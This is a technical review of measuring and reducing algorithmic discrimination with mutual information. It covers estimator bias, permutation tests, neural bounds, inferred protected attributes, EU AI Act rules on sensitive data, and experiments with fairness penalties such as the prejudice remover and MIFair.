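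The choice of definition can change the result. When the coding test has the extra point, all the dependence comes through the exempt feature, and the definition Dutta and colleagues use gives zero unique information. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 0.16 bits, half of the visible total, so it would count an employer's legitimate use of the test as partly non-exempt. But for the employer who ignores the test and hires by postcode, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 0.028 bits, while Dutta and colleagues' definition gives zero. Each definition handles one of these cases well and the other badly, so satisfying more axioms does not settle which is better for measuring discrimination.

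### Who supplies the causal model and the exemptions?

The right causal model is often hard to obtain. Even with the right model, M* can be hard to compute when there are many background factors, because the number of ways to divide them doubles with each added factor. The framework also assumes that S is independent of these factors. This assumption can fail in a pool of applicants even if it holds in the whole population, for example if women apply for a job only when they are especially well qualified.

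The choice of exempt features affects the result even more directly. Exempting every feature makes the measure zero by definition, so an employer who controls the list can pass any audit that uses the measure. Dutta and colleagues exempted weekly working hours in their study of US census data. That is a natural choice for explaining differences in income, but someone who thinks women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care might reject this exemption. The team says researchers should work with lawyers and social scientists to decide which features to exempt.

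Exempting a feature also exempts any bias within it. In the coding-test example, men get an extra point that has nothing to do with their ability to code, and the framework exempts all of the resulting dependence, just as it would if the point reflected a real difference in skill. An employer can defend selecting for skill, but that doesn't justify using a test that measures skill wrongly, so someone has to check the test before exempting it.

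## Estimating the information from limited data

In the examples so far, the probabilities were known, but an auditor usually has only a sample of decisions. The obvious method is to count how many people in each group received each decision, turn the counts into shares, and put the shares into the formula for mutual information. The result, called the plug-in estimate, tends to be too high when there is little or no real dependence between group and decision, and it can be much too high with many groups or a small sample.

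### Why counts overstate dependence

Suppose a bank decides by lottery, so its decisions have nothing to do with S. In any finite sample, the approval rates of different groups will still differ a little by chance. The plug-in estimate treats these differences as dependence, and because it can never be negative, the errors don't cancel out over repeated samples. With g groups, k possible outcomes and N people, the estimate for two independent variables averages roughly

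(g − 1)(k − 1) / (2N) nats.

This follows because multiplying the estimate in nats by 2N gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for a table of counts. Under independence, that statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (g − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

For two groups, a yes/no decision and 1,000 people, the bias is only 0.0007 bits. An auditor who combines five ethnic groups, two sexes and two age bands has 20 groups, and the formula then gives 19/2,000 = 0.0095 nats, or about 0.014 bits, from chance alone. Two groups of equal size would need approval rates of about 57% and 43% to have the same mutual information.

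The problem is worse for features with many values. With 1,000 postcodes, two equal-sized groups and a sample of 10,000 people, the formula gives 999/20,000 = 0.05 nats, or about 0.07 bits, even if both groups are spread evenly across the city. If ten people are sampled from each postcode, only about a quarter of the postcodes will have exactly five from each group, and the rest will look at least slightly segregated. The formula is a little low for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives 0.076 bits. An auditor who took this figure at face value would think that postcodes reveal more than twice as much about group membership as the decisions in the 60/40 example, which carry 0.029 bits.

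### Permutation tests and bias corrections

A permutation test shows how much dependence chance alone would produce. The auditor keeps the decisions fixed, randomly shuffles the group labels among the people, and recomputes the estimate. Shuffling destroys any real dependence but preserves the group sizes and the overall approval rate. After about a thousand shuffles, the auditor checks how often the shuffled estimates are at least as high as the original.

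With the 20 groups, the shuffled values will average about 0.014 bits, and about 5% of them will exceed 0.022. An estimate of 0.015 bits from the unshuffled data is therefore consistent with no dependence, while 0.030 bits would be strong evidence of dependence. With the 1,000 postcodes, the shuffled values will cluster around 0.076 bits, and only about 5% will exceed 0.082. The test can usually detect a real dependence of 0.01 bits in the postcode data, even though the bias is several times larger.

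The auditor can correct the estimate by subtracting either the value given by the formula, a method that goes back to the psychologist George Miller in 1955, or the average of the shuffled values. An estimate of 0.030 bits for the 20 groups then becomes 0.016 bits. Corrected values sometimes fall below zero, and rounding them up to zero would bring back some of the upward bias if the auditor later averaged them over several branches or years.

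The formula fails when most values occur only once. In an extreme case, 10,000 customers in two equal groups each have their own account number. The plug-in estimate is then a full bit, because every number in the sample belongs to just one group. The formula subtracts only 0.72 bits, leaving 0.28. Shuffling works better because every shuffle also gives one bit, so the corrected estimate is zero. However, the permutation test then cannot detect a relationship even if one exists.

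A non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness when there are many groups. Suppose a bank approves half the applicants in 19 groups of 50 people each, but only 30% in the twentieth. The true mutual information is 0.006 bits, and a test at the usual 5% level will detect it less than a third of the time, because it checks for differences among all 20 groups at once. Comparing the twentieth group with everyone else would detect the gap about three quarters of the time, but the auditor would have to choose that group before looking at the data.

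### Credit scores and other continuous data

A credit score may take a different value for every applicant, so the auditor can't simply count how often each score occurs. The auditor can sort scores into bins, but this can hide dependence. In the earlier example where every man scores 0.5 and women score either 0 or 1, the score carries one bit of information about sex. Two bins divided at 0.6 retain only 0.31 bits. Narrower bins lose less information but have fewer people in each, which increases the upward bias.

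Nearest-neighbour methods avoid bins. A version that Brian Ross published in 2014 handles one categorical variable, such as S, and one continuous variable, such as a score. For each person, it finds the distance to the *k*-th closest score in the same group, and then counts how many people from all groups have scores within that distance. If that number is *m*, the group has N_s members and the sample has N, the person contributes roughly

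log(N / N_s) + log(k / m).

Suppose there are two groups of 500 and *k* is 3. Where the groups mix evenly, about six people lie within the distance, so the contribution is log 2 + log ½ = 0. Where the groups do not overlap, only the three people from the same group lie within it, so the contribution is log 2, or one bit. The estimate is the average contribution across everyone, with a small adjustment to the logarithms for finite samples.

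Nearest-neighbour estimation works well for one score or a handful of features. With hundreds of features, a person's nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than anyone else, and the estimate depends heavily on how the auditor scales income against age or the number of past debts.

### Using a classifier as the estimator

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turn the problem around. Estimating how scores are distributed in each group is hard, but predicting the group from the score is an ordinary classification task. They train a second model, separate from the one under audit, that outputs a probability ρ(s|ŷ) for each group given a person's score. The estimate is then

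I(Ŷ;S) ≈ (1/N) Σ log [ ρ(sᵢ|ŷᵢ) / (share of group sᵢ) ].

Each term divides the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true group by that group's share of the sample, then takes the logarithm. If the score doesn't help the classifier predict the group, the ratio is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0. The auditor needs only scores, groups and, for some criteria, recorded outcomes, so the method works on a secret model or even on human decisions.

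The team also considered a simpler measure, the average ratio between the probability of a score in one group and its probability in another. This measure needs a separate ratio for every pair of groups, and a single person whose group seemed almost impossible can dominate the average. Mutual information needs no pairwise comparisons. It also has an upper limit, H(S), and the team divides it by this limit.

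For separation, a second classifier predicts the group from the target alone, and the estimate is the average of log [ρ(s|y,ŷ) / ρ(s|y)]. For sufficiency, the denominator is ρ(s|ŷ) instead. Steinberg and colleagues tried all three estimates on simulated data with 1,000 people, 70% of them in one group. They obtained these normalised values by cross-validation, so each classifier made predictions only for people outside its training data.

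| Simulated situation | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions equally good for both groups | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Predictions shifted for one group | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Target shifted for one group, predictions unrelated to group | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Predictions more variable for one group | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

The last row shows dependence that a comparison of average predictions would miss. True mutual information is never negative. The small negative estimates arise when a classifier does slightly worse on new people than it would by always predicting the group shares. Evaluating the classifier on the people it was trained on removes these negative values, but a classifier that has partly memorised those people will find dependence that isn't there.

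The classifier's errors are a bigger problem. For independence, an imperfect classifier lowers the estimate, on average, by exactly the divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a classifier fails because it is badly specified or because the score is fair. An auditor can at least check the classifier's sensitivity by adding a known group difference to the scores and seeing whether the estimate reflects it.

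Estimates for separation and sufficiency can be too high or too low, because each is the difference between the uncertainty left by two classifiers. Suppose the target leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty about the group and the score removes none of it. If the classifier that uses only the target is too simple and leaves 0.95 bits, while the one that uses both the target and the score leaves the correct 0.90, the auditor will report 0.05 bits of dependence that doesn't exist.

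These formulas assume that S is categorical. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) extends the separation measure to continuous attributes such as age by replacing the classifiers with models that predict a probability distribution over ages.

### Neural lower and upper bounds

Images, text and the internal representations of neural networks can have thousands of dimensions. Researchers often estimate their information about S with another neural network. A well-known method is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation, 2018), which trains a network T to give high values to real pairs of a representation z and a group s, and low values to pairs in which the group comes from a different person, s′. For any such network,

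I(Z;S) ≥ E[T(z,s)] − log E[exp T(z,s′)].

Training raises the right-hand side, and a perfect network would make it equal to the mutual information. InfoNCE, another common method, also gives a lower bound.

A lower bound can show that dependence exists. If the bound is reliably 0.3 bits, the representation carries at least 0.3 bits about S. A bound of zero doesn't show independence, because the network may have failed to find the dependence. This matters most when someone trains a model to make the bound small. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, point out that the bound can collapse without restricting the true dependence.

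For example, a representation could consist of a random yes/no value and a second value that is equal to the first for men and opposite for women. Comparing the two values reveals everyone's sex, so the representation contains one bit of information about sex if half the people are women. But neither value alone helps predict sex, and logistic regression on both can do no better than assign everyone the overall shares of men and women as probabilities. A lower bound based on this model is therefore zero, even though a later user with a slightly more flexible model will find the information.

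An upper bound would give real assurance. CLUB (2020) learns the probability of each group given the representation, q(s|z), and computes

E[log q(s|z)] − E[log q(s′|z)],

where s′ again comes from a different person. This is an upper bound if q is exactly right. It can be a loose one. In the city where 90% of each group live in their own postcode, the true information between postcode and group is 0.53 bits, but the CLUB formula gives 1.27, more than the one bit of uncertainty there was to begin with.

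The guarantee also fails when the classifier q is wrong. If q ignores the representation and always predicts the group shares, the two terms are equal, so the supposed upper bound is zero however much the representation reveals about the group. Like MINE, CLUB can therefore give false assurance when its classifier is too weak.

### What a sample can certify

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a limit on methods that give a lower bound on mutual information with high confidence, whatever the distribution of the data. From N samples, the bound cannot be much larger than a multiple of log N, so the number of samples needed to certify a large value grows exponentially with that value. This is because one can't tell from a sample in which nothing repeats whether the variable has a great many possible values or vastly more.

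This limit is rarely a problem in fairness work, because information about S can't exceed H(S), which is one bit for two equal groups and 3.3 bits for ten. It is a serious problem when estimating the information between, say, images and their captions.

Auditors have the opposite problem of certifying that a value is *small*. If every person in the sample has a different set of features, the sample is consistent with each possible set belonging to only one group, in which case the features would reveal S completely. Auditors can rule this out only by making an assumption, for example that people with similar features have similar chances of belonging to each group. Yes/no decisions need no such assumption, because auditors can count many people with each decision. Certifying that a bank's decisions carry little information about race is therefore much easier than certifying the same of its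 applicants' data.

### The FairEnc comparison

Elhabebe and colleagues compared two estimators in a model that detects glaucoma from eye scans. They wanted the model's representation of a scan to carry little information about the patient's race, gender, ethnicity or language. They rejected MINE and InfoNCE on theoretical grounds and tested CLUB against their own estimator, which learns a dictionary of 64 reference points. Their estimator gives each scan 64 weights that add up to one, with larger weights for closer reference points. It then averages the weights within each group and applies the plug-in formula.

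They trained the model three times with each estimator, and the table gives the averages and standard deviations. Both gaps are averages over the four attributes. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with glaucoma above those without it, and a score of 50 is chance.

| Estimator | Selection-rate gap, points | Separation gap in error rates, points | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
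| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

The dictionary does better on every average, but this is weak evidence because each estimator had only three runs and the spreads overlap. The experiment also compares only the fairness of the resulting models. It can't show which estimator is more accurate, because the true mutual information is unknown.

The team rejected MINE because it gives a lower bound, but with enough data, the dictionary estimate is a lower bound too. Drawing a reference point at random according to a scan's weights processes the scan's representation, and processing can't add information about S. If every scan had equal weights on all 64 points, the estimate would be zero whatever the representation contained. The estimate is also noisy for small groups because the team computes it on batches of 32 scans. A group that makes up 2% of patients would be absent from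 about half of all batches.

### Conditional information and shrinking subgroups

Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate because conditioning splits the sample into a smaller one for each class of C. I(Ŷ;S|C) is an average over these classes, so the biases of the small samples add up. The table shows the average estimate a lottery would produce with 1,000 people, two equal groups and an approval rate of one half. The true value is zero in every row.

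| Number of classes | People in each | Average estimate, bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

With two people in each class, a quarter of the classes will by chance contain people who differ in both group and decision. The estimate for each of these classes is one bit, so the average is 0.25 bits. With one person in each class, no comparison is possible, and the estimate is zero even if the lender discriminates openly. Adding more conditions can therefore make a fair lender look biased at first, but once every class contains only one person, any lender will look fair.

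Fifty occupations and four levels of education already make 200 classes. Shuffling still helps if the auditor shuffles group labels only among people in the same class. Classes with only one group or only one decision add nothing to the test, so it is good practice to report how many people are in the remaining classes.

If the conditioning variable is continuous, such as income, almost nobody has an exact match, so the auditor has to compare people with similar incomes. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if a test of conditional independence keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every continuous distribution, it can't detect any particular form of dependence more than 5% of the time. A useful test therefore has to assume something about how smoothly the decisions and the group shares vary with income.

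### Noise added to protect privacy

Sometimes the auditor can't see the exact counts. Under differential privacy, a data holder adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. The amount of noise needed depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most it can change when one person's record changes. It also depends on a parameter ε, which sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

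Vologdin and colleagues explain why mutual information is poorly suited to this. Its sensitivity is of order (log n)/n for n records, and its value is close to zero in the cases where someone wants to confirm that the data are nearly fair, so the noise can be much larger than the value. They prove that their substitute, twice the square of the total variation distance, has a sensitivity of at most 16/n.

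With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the substitute needs noise with an average size of 0.0016. For approval rates of 60% and 40% in equal groups, the substitute is 0.02, which is detectable despite the noise. For rates of 51% and 49%, it is 0.0002, and the noise hides it completely. With only 500 records, the noise would average 0.032 and hide even the 60/40 gap. The factor of 16 also means that the substitute has no obvious advantage in sensitivity at 10,000 records, since log 10,000 is only about 9. The advantage becomes clear with millions of records.

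### When nobody recorded the sensitive attribute

All these estimators require values of S for at least a sample, but often nobody has recorded them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, list the usual reasons: privacy law, people who prefer not to answer, and rules such as those barring American creditors from collecting applicants' race or sex.

Auditors often infer race from names and addresses instead. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial composition of people who share the applicant's surname and then adjusts for the neighbourhood. Suppose 30% of people with the applicant's surname are black, and black people are three times as likely as others to live on the applicant's block. The odds that the applicant is black rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%. The calculation assumes that surname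 and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

If an auditor infers group membership with random errors, the measured dependence is lower than the true dependence. In the 60/40 example, suppose that the auditor assigns 20% of each group to the wrong group, regardless of the decision. The approval rates of the inferred groups are then 56% and 44%, and the information falls from 0.029 to 0.010 bits.

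Errors related to the decision can make the estimate too high or too low. In the city with two postcodes, if a bank approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, its decisions carry 0.53 bits about the true group. An auditor who infers group from postcode will estimate a full bit, because the inference and the decision both depend on postcode. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that weak proxies can lead to over- or underestimates of bias.

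Dependence can even vanish. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two groups of equal size and one feature, X, between 0 and 1. In the first group, 80% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 20% between 0.75 and 1. In the second, 60% are between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The best guess of a person's group is therefore the first if X is at most 0.5 and the second if X is higher, which is right for 90% of people.

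Now suppose the model predicts X + 0.3 for everyone with X up to 0.5, and X − 0.2 for everyone else. In both inferred groups, the predictions are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so they are independent of the inferred attribute. But 60% of the true first group have predictions above 0.55, compared with 40% of the true second group. A bank with a pass mark of 0.55 would have the same approval rates as in the 60/40 example. Its decisions would contain 0.029 bits of information about S, while an audit based on the inferred groups would measure zero.

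The method assigns 20% of the first group to the second, and these people all have high values of X, which hides the difference. Generali Lince and colleagues also show that a model that is fair when given people's true groups can become unfair when given inferred ones. In their example, 25% of one group and 50% of the other score above 0.625 when the model is given inferred groups.

### Using probabilities instead of guesses

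Converting a 56% probability that a person is black into a definite label discards information. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues keep the probabilities and combine them with true labels for a small part of the sample. They estimate the selection-rate gap in two ways. The weighted estimate counts that person as 0.56 of a black applicant and 0.44 of a non-black one. The regression estimate fits a straight line to decisions against probabilities and takes its slope as the gap.

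The two estimates differ in the two-postcode city, where everyone in the north has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group and everyone in the south has a 10% probability. If the bank decides by postcode, the true gap is 80 points. The weighted estimate is exactly right, while the regression estimate is an impossible 125 points. If the bank instead reads S directly and approves only the first group, the true gap is 100 points, which matches the regression estimate, while the weighted estimate is only 64 points.

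Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same probability of belonging to the group, those who actually belong must be more likely to get the outcome. Among people in the same group, those with higher probabilities must be more likely to get it. If both relationships are reversed, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the upper and lower estimates swap. They use the small labelled sample to check these conditions.

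They tested this on models that predict who votes, in six southern American states where voters report their race. They used 150,000 voters per state but revealed the true race of only 1,500. The resulting ranges contained the true gap in every test, after allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method by Kallus and colleagues. The earlier ranges were usually too wide to show which group was ahead.

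A range for the gap in approval rates also gives a minimum and a maximum for the mutual information. If the two groups are the same size, a gap of at least 10 points means the mutual information is at least 0.007 bits. A gap of at most 10 points means it is at most about 0.05 bits, the value when the approval rates are 10% and 0%. Knowing the overall approval rate can lower this maximum.

Without true labels, much depends on assumptions. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, treat S as a hidden variable that makes some features cluster, and estimate each person's probability of belonging to each cluster. This requires assuming the right number of groups and the right type of distribution within each. The data don't guarantee that the clusters correspond to race rather than age or occupation. When several features could define the clusters,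 Lin and Booth suggest that users who emphasise fairness choose the feature whose clusters have the most similar outcomes. An auditor should not do this, because it favours whichever groups show the least disparity.

### EU rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal attributes such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, with some exceptions. The prohibition also applies to inferred attributes. Papageorgiou argues that a guess about someone's ethnicity counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong. An auditor who infers S may therefore face the same legal restrictions as one who asks people directly, while getting less reliable data.

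The EU's AI Act originally included an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission proposed amending the Act to extend this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies responded that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

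The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says it widens the legal basis but still requires strict necessity. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the exception is now in a new Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers beyond high-risk systems. For high-risk systems, the provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not achieve the purpose. It must also limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

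These conditions favour simple estimators. The plug-in estimate and its permutation test need only a table of how many people in each group received each decision, so a bank can delete the individual records of ethnicity as soon as it has counted them. A classifier-based or neural estimate needs each person's group, along with their score or features, until training ends.

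## Experiments that penalise information in the predictions

Developers can also use an estimate of I(Ŷ;S) while they train a model. They add it to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + η × Î(Ŷ;S)

The prediction loss measures how poorly the model fits the recorded outcomes. The penalty weight η (eta) sets how much of that fit the developer will give up to remove information about S. If η is zero, training minimises only the prediction loss.

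### How the prejudice remover works

Kamishima and colleagues applied this idea to logistic regression in 2012 and called the penalty a "prejudice remover". For the census task of predicting high incomes, training repeats four steps:

1. Compute each person's probability of a high income from the model's current weights.
2. Average these probabilities within each group to get q_s, and over everyone to get q.
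3. Calculate the information as if the averages were the groups' rates of favourable decisions, with π_s as each group's share of the population: Î(Ŷ;S) = Σ π_s [ q_s ln(q_s/q) + (1−q_s) ln((1−q_s)/(1−q)) ].
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total loss.

If the averages are 60% and 40% in groups of equal size, the penalty is 0.020 nats per person. A weight of 15 raises that to 0.30. For comparison, a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a prediction loss of 0.69 nats per person.

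In their 2011 version, Kamishima and colleagues replaced the average in step 2 with the model's probability for an imaginary person with the group's average features. This approximated the information badly, because probability is not a straight-line function of the model's score. Suppose 90% of a group have a score of −1, which gives a probability of 27%, and the other 10% have a score of 9, which gives almost 100%. The group's average probability is 34%, but its average score is 0, which gives a probability of 50%.

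Differentiating the penalty shows whom it affects. It pushes a person's score down (or up, if negative) with a force of

η p(1−p) [ logit(q_s) − logit(q) ],

where p is the person's own probability and logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)). The bracket is the same for everyone in a group, and p(1−p) is largest at 50%, so the penalty mostly moves borderline cases. It takes no account of whether the person actually had a high income. Only the prediction loss does that, by pulling the score towards the recorded outcome with a force of 1−p or p. In the 60/40 example, take someone from the favoured group who has a probability of 50% and did have a high income. The two forces balance when η is about 5.

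The prejudice remover fits a separate set of weights for each group, so the finished model needs a person's sex as an input to make a prediction. It reduces indirect dependence partly by using S directly, which could itself be disparate treatment under American law.

### The census income experiment

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method by five-fold cross-validation on the same census records they used to study the effect of deleting gender, with 13 other features. They mainly compared it with a method by Calders and Verwer, which fits a separate naive Bayes model to each sex, then adjusts how common high incomes are in each model until the gap between the sexes in predictions is close to zero.

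The last two columns of the table are estimates, namely the rates that best reproduce the paper's gap and its two indices, given that a third of the records are of women.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap | Men predicted high | Women predicted high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression without gender | 0.850 | 0.184 | 26% | 7% |
| Prejudice remover, weight 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 19% | 5% |
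| Prejudice remover, weight 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 6% | 1% |
| Prejudice remover, weight 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | unclear | unclear |
| Calders and Verwer's method | 0.813 | −0.002 | 21–25% | 21–25% |

These accuracies overstate how well the models perform, because about 76% of the people in the records have low incomes. A model that predicts "low" for everyone would score about 0.76 and have no gap. The prejudice remover keeps less than half of logistic regression's advantage over that model at weight 15, and almost none at weight 30.

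The estimated rates also show that the penalty narrowed the gap by reducing predictions of high income for both sexes. Women's rate was about 28% of men's without the penalty and about 19% at weight 15, so women were worse off by the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses. This is probably because the penalty acts on average probabilities, while the model predicts a high income only when a person's probability exceeds 50%. The prediction loss keeps the overall average near 24%, the share of people who have high incomes. As the penalty draws everyone's probability towards that average, fewer people exceed 50%. A user could lower the threshold, but would then have to measure the gap again.

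At weight 30, no single pair of rates fits all the reported figures. The five test runs probably differed, perhaps with gaps in opposite directions that partly cancelled when averaged.

Calders and Verwer's method is more accurate than the penalty at weight 15 and leaves a smaller gap, and Kamishima and colleagues concede that it removes prejudice more efficiently. They object that it would raise the credit scores of everyone in a disadvantaged group equally, although people differ in their ability to repay. But adding the same amount to every score preserves the order within the group, so the applicants with the highest scores still get approved first.

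Later work supports the simpler approach. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) benchmarks ten fairness methods, including the prejudice remover. It cites a result by Cruz and Hardt that methods that alter the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off than applying a separate threshold for each group to the best available classifiers. However, separate thresholds also require S at the time of the decision.

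### A synthetic test with two features

Kamishima and colleagues argue that their penalty, unlike Calders and Verwer's method, can distinguish between features. To show this, they simulated 20,000 people in two groups of equal expected size. The first feature is a random number ε, unrelated to S. The second is ε + 1 in one group and ε − 1 in the other. The target is positive if the two features add up to zero or more.

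Without a penalty, the model gives both features a weight of about 11 and selects about 69% of one group and 31% of the other. With a penalty weight of 150, the feature weights in one group are 55.3 and −53.0. The second is slightly smaller in magnitude, which the paper takes as evidence that the penalty pushes the model towards ignoring the feature that depends on S.

That reading of the weights is wrong, because a model that gives a feature a weight of −53.0 is not ignoring it. The penalty does have the intended effect, however. Both features contain the same ε, so the two large weights almost cancel, and a different constant for each group removes what remains of the group difference. The resulting score is about 2.3ε − 0.6 in one group and 2.0ε − 0.5 in the other, so the model selects about 40% of each group, much as it would if it used only the first feature.

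The method became unstable at penalty weights above 200 because the total loss then has many local minima. At these points, small adjustments don't reduce the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

### Penalties for neural networks

Researchers still use the prejudice remover as a baseline. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare it with penalties on other measures of dependence, and argue that small changes in a model's weights can undo the fairness that existing penalties achieve. They instead penalise the angle between the two groups' distributions of predictions, and report better group fairness with competitive accuracy on four tabular datasets and one image dataset.

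They also prove that for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, their measure is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference on which mutual information is based. This doesn't hold for yes/no decisions, where approval rates of 60% and 40% give 0.160 for their measure and 0.081 nats for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A smaller penalty is not an advantage in itself, since the developer can increase its weight.

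*A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, 2026) keeps mutual information as the penalty and adapts it to neural networks. These networks are trained by small adjustments, which the information in the decisions can't guide because a decision changes only when the model's probability crosses 50%. The method therefore treats each decision as a random draw with the model's probability, which amounts to using the same group averages as Kamishima and colleagues. The penalty also pools people who have similar features, to steady the estimate where data are sparse, and averages over ten runs of the network with random parts switched off, so that it depends less on overconfident predictions. The finished model does not need S, unlike the prejudice remover.

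Like the prejudice index, this penalty can differ from the information in the actual decisions. It is too high, for example, if a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 40% and everyone in the other 10%. Nobody passes the 50% threshold, so the decisions carry no information about S, but the penalty is positive. In one test the penalty was instead too low, by less than 2% where the network was confident and by 20–25% where it was least certain. Incremona and colleagues call the penalty conservative, meaning that it may overestimate dependence but never underestimate it. That is true only relative to the same penalty computed from the averaged network, not relative to the decisions people receive.

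They tested the method on 50,000 simulated people with two sensitive attributes, and on the 2001 Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation and the sensitive attributes are sex and age. The rivals were:

- adversarial training, in which a second network tries to infer S and the first learns to prevent it;
- changing some labels in the training data;
- giving some training records more weight;
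- reversing borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group.

The table shows each method at one setting. For the new penalty, it uses settings that the paper highlights, equivalent to an η of 2.3 on the simulated data and 0.25 on the census data. Information is probably measured in nats.

| Method | Simulated: information | Simulated: accuracy | Dutch census: information | Dutch census: accuracy |
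| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.0229 | 0.792 | 0.0126 | 0.796 |
| Information penalty | 0.0113 | 0.787 | 0.0097 | 0.776 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0122 | 0.785 | 0.0104 | 0.781 |
| Changed labels | 0.0135 | 0.774 | 0.0099 | 0.763 |
| Reweighted records | 0.0127 | 0.771 | 0.0097 | 0.761 |
| Reversed decisions | 0.0115 | 0.769 | 0.0096 | 0.759 |

On the simulated data, the penalty halves the information and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. On the real data, it removes only 23% of the information and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The gap in selection rates shrinks even less, by about 12%, because information grows roughly with the square of the gap.

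The penalty clearly beats the three simpler methods, but its advantage over adversarial training is doubtful. At the strongest setting on the simulated data, adversarial training reaches 0.0105 with an accuracy of 0.782, while the penalty on the same type of network reaches 0.0107 with 0.774. The results have no error margins, and Incremona and colleagues chose which simulated setting to highlight by looking at the test results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

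They also changed the simulated people's sensitive attributes, redrew the two features that depend on those attributes, and counted how often the decision changed. The penalty halved the information but reduced the share of comparisons in which the decision changed only from 51% to 44%. Some decisions would change even if S had no influence, because redrawing the features adds chance variation.

### Several attributes and several classes

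Penalising dependence on combinations of attributes is harder than penalising dependence on a single attribute. In 2021, Kang and colleagues tested an information penalty on US census records. It cut the average gap between men and women by 29%, while accuracy fell from 0.830 to 0.816. For combinations of gender and race, it cut the average gap by only 1.5%.

Three of the competing methods reached exactly zero disparity by giving everyone the same prediction. Kang and colleagues had selected the version of each method with the least disparity on validation data, and no version can have less disparity than a constant prediction. A fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of a constant prediction for comparison.

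Monnier and colleagues' MIFair generalises the prejudice remover. A developer first chooses what should be independent of S: the prediction, the prediction among people with positive outcomes, or whether the prediction is correct. The penalty estimates the relevant mutual information from average probabilities in every combination of groups. This estimate needs enough people in each combination, so Monnier and colleagues trained on all 33,916 census records at once instead of in small batches.

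The experiments used eight groups defined by race, sex and family relationship. A penalty weight of about 0.16 brought every pair of groups within 20 percentage points of each other in the share predicted to have high incomes. Equal opportunity required a weight of about 13 to meet the same limit. Equal opportunity is measured only on the quarter of people who have high incomes, so the estimates for small groups are noisier. Penalising differences in overall accuracy widened some of the gaps in equal opportunity.

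Monnier and colleagues divided people into 20 groups by race and sex, and used a 2020 method by Cho and colleagues for comparison. That method penalises the distance between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. The "total deviation" in the table is the sum of these distances over the 20 groups, in percentage points.

| Penalty strength, share of maximum | MIFair: accuracy | MIFair: total deviation | MIFair: information | Cho: accuracy | Cho: total deviation | Cho: information |
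| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.846 | 110 | 0.0283 | 0.846 | 110 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 61 | 0.029 | 0.760 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.827 | 54 | 0.012 | 0.676 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 19 | 0.0045 | 0.602 | 8 | 0.0054 |

The value of 0.32 must be a misprint, since almost equal selection rates cannot carry so much information. At the two strongest settings, the rival is less accurate than a model that always predicts "low", which would score roughly 0.75. The rival was probably badly tuned for this task, so beating it is weak evidence for MIFair. MIFair's own figures are more useful. At the strongest setting, it removes 84% of the information but keeps only about 40% of its advantage over always predicting "low", a trade-off similar to that of the prejudice remover in 2012.

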